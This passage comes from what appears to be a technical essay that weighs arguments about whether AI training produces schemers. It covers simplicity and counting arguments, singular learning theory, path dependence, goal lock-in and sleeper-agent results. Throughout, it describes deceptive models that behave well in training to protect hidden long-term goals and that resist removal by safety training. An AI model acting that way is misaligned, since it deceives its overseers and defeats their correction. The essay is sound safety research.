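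Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down a model's algorithm. He divides a model into a world model, an optimization procedure and an objective, and assumes that only the objective differs between schemers and aligned models. An aligned objective has to specify what the trainers want, either in full or through a precise pointer to it. A schemer can have any long-term objective, including a simple one such as making paperclips, so its simplicity advantage grows as the intended goal gets more complicated.

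This argument can be stated fairly directly in terms of λ. If a schemer behaves the same in training whatever it ultimately wants, the weights that encode its goal can vary without changing the loss, so they contribute nothing to λ. Suppose an aligned model's goal constrains *a* directions in parameter space, while a schemer needs *l* constrained directions to make its goal long-term and *r* for the reasoning that leads from the goal to good behaviour in training. If the loss is quadratic in all these directions, the schemer's λ is lower than the aligned model's by (*a* − *l* − *r*)/2. Hubinger in effect sets *r* to zero, because he thinks the extra reasoning takes more computation when the model runs but no more weights. Carlsmith thinks this reasoning may need its own parameters, which could make the schemer more complex.

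Carlsmith also argues that *a* is small. He first estimates that a network with a trillion parameters uses at most about a million of them to represent a concept such as honesty. But a schemer has to represent honesty too, so the aligned model needs extra parameters only to turn the concept into a goal. If the network had 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals, 50 bits would be enough to specify one. At one parameter per bit, the schemer needs at most 50 fewer parameters than the aligned model.

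Work in singular learning theory has made related arguments about misalignment in general. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that training can lead to simpler but less aligned behaviour even if perfectly aligned behaviour is the unique minimum of the population loss. A large enough advantage in simplicity can outweigh a slightly worse fit. Such arguments assume that training favours the same solutions as the Bayesian posterior, an assumption that *Patterning* calls a hypothesis rather than a theorem.

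### The counting argument

Many discussions of scheming combine the simplicity argument with a counting argument. In Carlsmith's presentation, an aligned model needs a fairly specific goal to perform well in training, whereas a very wide range of goals could motivate a schemer to do so. There are therefore more high-performing schemers than high-performing non-schemers, so other things equal we should expect SGD to produce a schemer. He doesn't accept this strict version, because SGD may favour one class of model regardless of how many models are in each class. He relies more on what he calls the "hazy" version, which says that because there are many ways to end up with a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a strong reason to dismiss it. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the same general form of argument, in which a kind of outcome is more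 likely if there are more outcomes of that kind.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. Almost every function that correctly answers a given 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems gets most of the others wrong, so counting functions would lead us to expect a network trained on those 992 to fail on new problems. In fact such networks generalize. Belrose and Pope blame the error on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we know of no reason to favour any, and which gives contradictory answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities.

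Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a model stores a goal separately from its other machinery. They see a goal as a way of describing patterns in behaviour, so they think we learn little about what training will produce by counting possible goals. They object to the simplicity argument because "simple" is ambiguous. If it means having a short description in a language that gives likely hypotheses short codes, then calling schemers simple just assumes that they are likely. They think the known biases of networks count against scheming. For example, networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, but a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. They put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less.

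Carlsmith answered in a comment on the essay with an analogy. If a town has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, and we know only that Bob ate at one of them, a Chinese restaurant is a reasonable guess. Learning that Bob once played golf, although the town has far more cinemas than golf courses, hardly changes that guess. Similarly, the fact that counting gives the wrong answer about overfitting doesn't show that it gives the wrong answer about goals. He agrees that direct evidence about the biases of SGD would matter much more than the count.

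In a more technical reply in the same discussion, Hubinger argues that we should count programs rather than functions. A program that memorizes its data has to fix many bits, while one that uses a short general rule fixes few and leaves the rest free. There are therefore more programs of the second kind, so the count correctly predicts generalization. But schemers would still outnumber aligned models in this count if making a goal long-term takes fewer bits than specifying the aligned goal, even if the shortest complete schemer is longer than the shortest aligned model. Belrose doubts that reasoning about abstract programs transfers to neural networks, and thinks the right measure is the distribution from which training draws the initial weights. Hubinger would also accept a count over parameter space, but doesn't think anyone understands that space well enough to do one.

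The two sides are closer here than the rest of the exchange suggests. Scherlis and Belrose's local volume uses this initialization distribution, and the image classifier they deliberately made to generalize badly had the smaller volume. Volume in parameter space therefore avoids at least one failure of the overfitting parody. Another commenter on the essay also believes that a sound version of the counting argument exists, based on compression or singular learning theory, but thinks a formal version is still out of reach. It is still unknown whether a schemer or an aligned model would have the larger volume.

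Volume also depends on both the number of solutions and the simplicity of each. If a schemer can have any of K separate goals, each with its own equally large region of parameter space, their combined free energy is lower than that of a single region by log K, which doesn't grow with the sample size n. If the goal can instead vary continuously in 50 directions that an aligned model would have to fix, λ is lower by 25 and the free energy is lower by 25 log n. For 10¹³ tokens, 2⁵⁰ separate goals lower the free energy by only 35 nats, compared with 748 nats for 50 free directions.

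### How closely the losses tie

Suppose a schemer and an aligned model make identical predictions on all the training data. The log-likelihood ratio between them is then zero at every data point, so the √n noise between tied optima vanishes, even if neither model matches the true distribution. Misspecification alone therefore doesn't prevent λ from determining which model the posterior favours. This is a significant point in favour of the simplicity argument, because Hubinger assumes that the two models behave identically in training. Each solution must still satisfy the relatively finite variance condition in its own neighbourhood. Otherwise its free energy could include a term like the n^(1/3) term in the curved Gaussian example, which grows faster than λ log n.

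Stopping training early doesn't necessarily break the tie either. Much of what a half-trained language model has yet to learn is about the world rather than its own goals, and learning it could lower both losses equally.

But if the losses are only approximately equal, they have to be extremely close. The table applies the break-even formula to a run of 10¹³ tokens, counting each saved parameter as one fewer constrained direction.

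| Assumed advantage of the schemer | Total advantage (nats) | Loss gap that cancels it (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁵⁰ separate goals instead of one | 35 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| 2¹⁰⁰ separate goals instead of one | 69 | 6.9 × 10⁻¹² |
| 50 fewer parameters | 748 | 7.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| A million fewer parameters | 15 million | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

A schemer with a 50-parameter advantage would lose its lead if it predicted worse by one nat on one token in 13 billion. The ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ comes from Carlsmith, who uses it to show that a large count can matter little. If each gradient step halves the set of possible goals, 100 steps are enough to offset that ratio, and a large run has many more.

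The difference in λ can also be compared with how fast the loss falls near the end of training. OPEN-1B's held-out loss fell by about 0.02 nats between 300 and 400 billion tokens. At that rate, a difference of 50 parameters, which is equivalent to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ nats per token, matches the gain from roughly 8,000 tokens of further training, far fewer than developers typically put in a single batch. If one solution is even slightly further along than the other when training stops, that can outweigh the difference in λ.

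Sampling noise also returns when the models' predictions differ slightly. With 10¹³ independent tokens, a standard deviation of 0.00024 nats per token in the log-likelihood ratio is enough to produce 748 nats of noise.

There are reasons to expect a schemer to have a higher loss than an aligned model, and other reasons to expect a lower one. Hubinger and Carlsmith agree that a schemer needs extra computation to work out that it should behave well. Carlsmith expects this disadvantage to outweigh the benefit of a simpler goal, and thinks a schemer that undermined its developers during training would probably perform worse still. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that a deceptive model can get a lower loss than an aligned one by exploiting flaws in what the developers specified. For example, if human raters reward a convincing wrong answer, an honest model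 loses reward by giving the right one.

Simplicity can also affect the loss directly. In the version of the argument that Carlsmith finds most compelling, a simpler goal frees parameters that the network can use to perform better. This version doesn't assume a posterior or require training to reach an optimum. It applies specifically to misspecified models, since a network that already matched its data exactly would have no use for spare parameters. But the effect is tiny. Under the scaling-law constants used earlier, 50 extra parameters would lower Chinchilla's loss by about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ nats per token.

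### Volume or path

Training would favour solutions with large volumes if it behaved like random sampling. Carlsmith describes work by Chris Mingard and collaborators suggesting that, in some settings, SGD acts as if it repeatedly drew random initial weights until one draw performed well enough. If so, the order in which a network acquires its abilities doesn't matter, which Hubinger calls low path dependence. Under high path dependence, the outcome is affected by which changes come first and how much each one improves performance. Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence, although he expects scheming in both cases. Carlsmith guesses that the path matters, and considers scheming more likely if it does.

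Some of the evidence for each view is weaker than it looks. Hubinger cites language models that generalized very differently after fine-tuning on the same data as evidence that the path matters. But as Carlsmith observes, different initial weights could cause this even if SGD behaved like random sampling. Hubinger also cites grokking as evidence that the path doesn't matter, because networks that grok eventually converge on an exact algorithm whatever they did earlier. Carlsmith replies that the order of learning could still influence which algorithm they converge on.

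Grokking is also poor evidence about runs that stop early, because the improvement comes long after the network has fitted its training data. The same applies to epoch-wise double descent, which Carlsmith mentions, where the test error falls again well after the training error has reached zero. One explanation is that the extra training gives SGD's inductive biases more time to work. Single-epoch pretraining of a language model stops before the model fits its data, so it would miss any selection for simplicity that happens this late.

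In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet tested more directly whether λ influences the outcome of training. They trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two algorithms fit the training data perfectly. One checks that the brackets nest properly, and the other checks that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Wang and Murfet estimated how each training example affected the LLC of each solution, then reweighted the data to raise the LLC of the solution they didn't want. This changed the proportion of networks that learned each algorithm.

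The result supports using λ to guide training, but it doesn't show that SGD samples from the posterior. The most useful examples were strings that were almost properly nested or had almost equal counts. Changing how often a network is trained on such strings also changes its gradients from the first step, so the path of training could also explain the result. The experiment also concerns solutions with perfect accuracy on the training data, which language models don't reach in pretraining.

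"Simplicity bias" can refer to the finding that networks fit simpler functions earlier in training, or to the finding that simple functions occupy more of parameter space. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier work for both. Stopping early should strengthen the first bias, because the network has had less time to learn complicated functions. The second determines which function the network learns only to the extent that training behaves like sampling.

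### Machinery that does not yet lower the loss

A small example shows how much the speed of learning can differ between solutions with the same λ. Suppose a network's output is the product of k weights, all starting at 0.01, and the correct output is 1. The loss is half the squared error. At the optimum only the product is constrained, so λ is 1/2 for every k. If gradient descent takes infinitesimally small steps, the product reaches half its target at

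- time 0.7 with one weight
- time 4.6 with two weights
- time 99 with three weights.

The gradient for each of the three weights is proportional to the product of the other two, so while all three are small, none of them has much effect on the loss. If training stops at time 50, their product is still below 0.00001.

Scheming may resemble the slow case, since it needs several parts that are useful only together. A long-term goal doesn't improve training performance unless the model also understands training and can reason about how to exploit it. Carlsmith notes that before then, training penalizes the goal whenever pursuing it sacrifices reward. He adds that the disadvantages of scheming may matter more early in training, when a network has less capacity to spare. The small transformers described earlier also learned common token pairs and short phrases before they formed induction heads.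 On this account, early stopping makes scheming less likely.

However, Hubinger expects the missing step to be short. Knowledge of the world and the ability to plan each lower the loss on their own, so training builds both whether or not they lead to scheming. Eventually the only change needed is to extend an existing goal into the long term, after which the model's ability to plan leads it to scheme. In the example, if two weights have already reached 1 and stay there, the third takes only 0.7 units of time to reach half its target. So the effect of early stopping depends on which abilities the model already has when training stops. Carlsmith thinks a sufficiently capable model may be close to understanding its situation by the end of pretraining, because it has learned so much relevant information from text.

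Carlsmith also asks whether SGD could find the change at all. SGD makes small adjustments, so each one would have to improve performance, and making a goal slightly longer-term might not. He doesn't think we can count on this obstacle, but if it exists, shorter training gives SGD less opportunity to get past it.

### Locking in an early goal

Early stopping could also preserve a schemer that longer training would have removed. Carlsmith expects a direct comparison of finished models to favour non-schemers, because schemers need extra reasoning. He therefore thinks the most likely route to scheming is for SGD to happen to find a suitable goal early and then get stuck at a local optimum. Longer training might eventually dislodge that goal.

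Hubinger explains why such a goal might be stable. Once a model behaves well only as a means to an end, its training performance is the same whatever that end is, so no gradient acts on the goal except through regularization such as weight decay. If changing the goal leaves every training prediction unchanged, the gradient in that direction is zero for each example, not just on average, so SGD noise can't move the goal either.

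Carlsmith doubts that goals would be so cleanly separate from abilities. If they are mixed together, training that improves the model's abilities could keep changing its goals, and then good behaviour wouldn't protect them. He also argues that this stability conflicts with a strong preference for simplicity. If SGD keeps replacing goals with simpler ones, a would-be schemer has less reason to behave well to protect its current goal. Early stopping reduces this conflict because it leaves less time for the goal to change, which makes lock-in more plausible. But it also weakens the simplicity argument, because SGD has less time to find the simplest goal.

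The same mechanism can lock in a good goal. Hubinger agrees that if a model acquires exactly the intended goal before it understands the training process, becoming a schemer would not improve its performance. He thinks a model is unlikely to learn a complex goal that early, because a rough approximation is good enough for most of training and each refinement improves performance less than the last. Carlsmith is more hopeful because he expects early training to leave a model's goal near the intended one. If that goal is a messy set of habits about the current task, redirecting it towards long-term power could take a larger change than correcting it slightly.

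### λ at the stopping point

The LLC is also not defined at a checkpoint where the loss is still falling. The repaired definition, based on behavioural divergence, would normally give a schemer and an aligned model with the same architecture the same value, so it gives no reason to expect one over the other. Their volumes at a fixed tolerance can still be compared, but which model has the larger volume can depend on the tolerance.

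Even if both models were at minima, a small difference in λ might not determine which has the lower free energy at realistic sample sizes. The remainder in the free energy formula depends on curvature. If a billion constrained directions were each more sharply curved by one part in a million in one model than in the other, its free energy would be about 500 nats higher, which is comparable to the 748 nats from 50 parameters. If the two models share most of their machinery, much of the remainder would cancel, but it would have to cancel almost completely for the difference in λ to determine the result.

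It is also unclear whether λ matches the idea of simplicity in the original argument. Code length depends on the programming language. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) notes that the choice of universal Turing machine, the abstract computer that runs the code, can make the probability of any function under a simplicity prior arbitrarily large or small. λ avoids this ambiguity because the network's architecture takes the place of the language. But it can then disagree with intuitions about code length, as in the counterexample where a random lookup table has a lower λ than the identity function.

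Carlsmith suggests testing the argument by its implications for schemers' goals. If SGD selected strongly for the simplest long-term goal and the path didn't matter, a network trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximizing the amount of hydrogen, because that goal was easiest to encode. He is sceptical of this prediction. Concepts that matter during training may be easier to turn into goals, but that would also make the intended goal easier to acquire.

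### What post-training changes

Most concern about scheming is about what happens after pretraining, when developers train a model to follow instructions, please human raters or complete long tasks. Hubinger guesses that pretraining alone won't produce schemers, because predicting text is such a simple objective that representing it adds little complexity to an aligned model. An objective such as maximizing human approval is more complex, which increases the schemer's relative advantage. Carlsmith's 25% estimate also applies to models that developers go on to train on diverse, long-horizon tasks.

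Post-training also uses far fewer examples, which gives complexity more weight relative to fit. With a million independent examples, an advantage of 50 parameters amounts to 345 nats, or 0.00035 nats per example. The losses still have to be close, but not nearly as close as in pretraining. However, post-training starts from one pretrained network and changes it for a limited time, so it is even harder to regard as a search through all of parameter space. The network's existing goals and abilities are likely to influence the result.

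In reinforcement learning, the posterior can favor a simpler policy even if it performs worse. Suppose developers regard a policy as safe if its regret is within some margin of the best possible. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* applies the break-even condition to this case. The posterior can still favor a policy outside the margin if its λ is lower by more than the margin times n/log n. For a margin of 0.01, the required difference is about 11 after 10,000 trajectories and 724 after a million. If SGD behaves like the posterior, shorter training therefore makes this kind of misalignment more likely. But such a policy earns noticeably less reward, whereas a successful schemer performs as well as an aligned model.

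Many developers also penalize the KL divergence between the new model's outputs and the pretrained model's. Belrose and Pope note that this makes reinforcement learning a form of Bayesian inference, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. However, this prior is over outputs, not weights. It doesn't distinguish between a schemer and an aligned model that produce the same outputs in training, so it gives no reason to choose between them by λ.

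Human feedback contains errors, and a preference for simplicity could either amplify or correct them. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* warns that a reward model, a network that learns to predict human preferences, may learn a simple but wrong pattern if that pattern fits the preferences about as well as the right one. Training a policy on that reward model would amplify the error. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* discusses the more hopeful possibility that, if a pretrained model already has a good concept of what its trainers intend, following that intention is simpler than reproducing their mistakes. This could help explain why strong models can learn from weaker ones without copying all their errors. In this case, if networks fit simpler patterns first, stopping training early would help by giving the model less time to learn the mistakes.

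Experiments on removing deception provide some evidence about lock-in. In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger cites his work on "sleeper agents", models that researchers deliberately trained to behave badly in response to a trigger. Safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. Another participant objects that the researchers trained the deception in directly, and that deception arising as a means to a model's own goal might respond differently. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how likely scheming is to arise, but they do suggest that post-training can fail to remove it.
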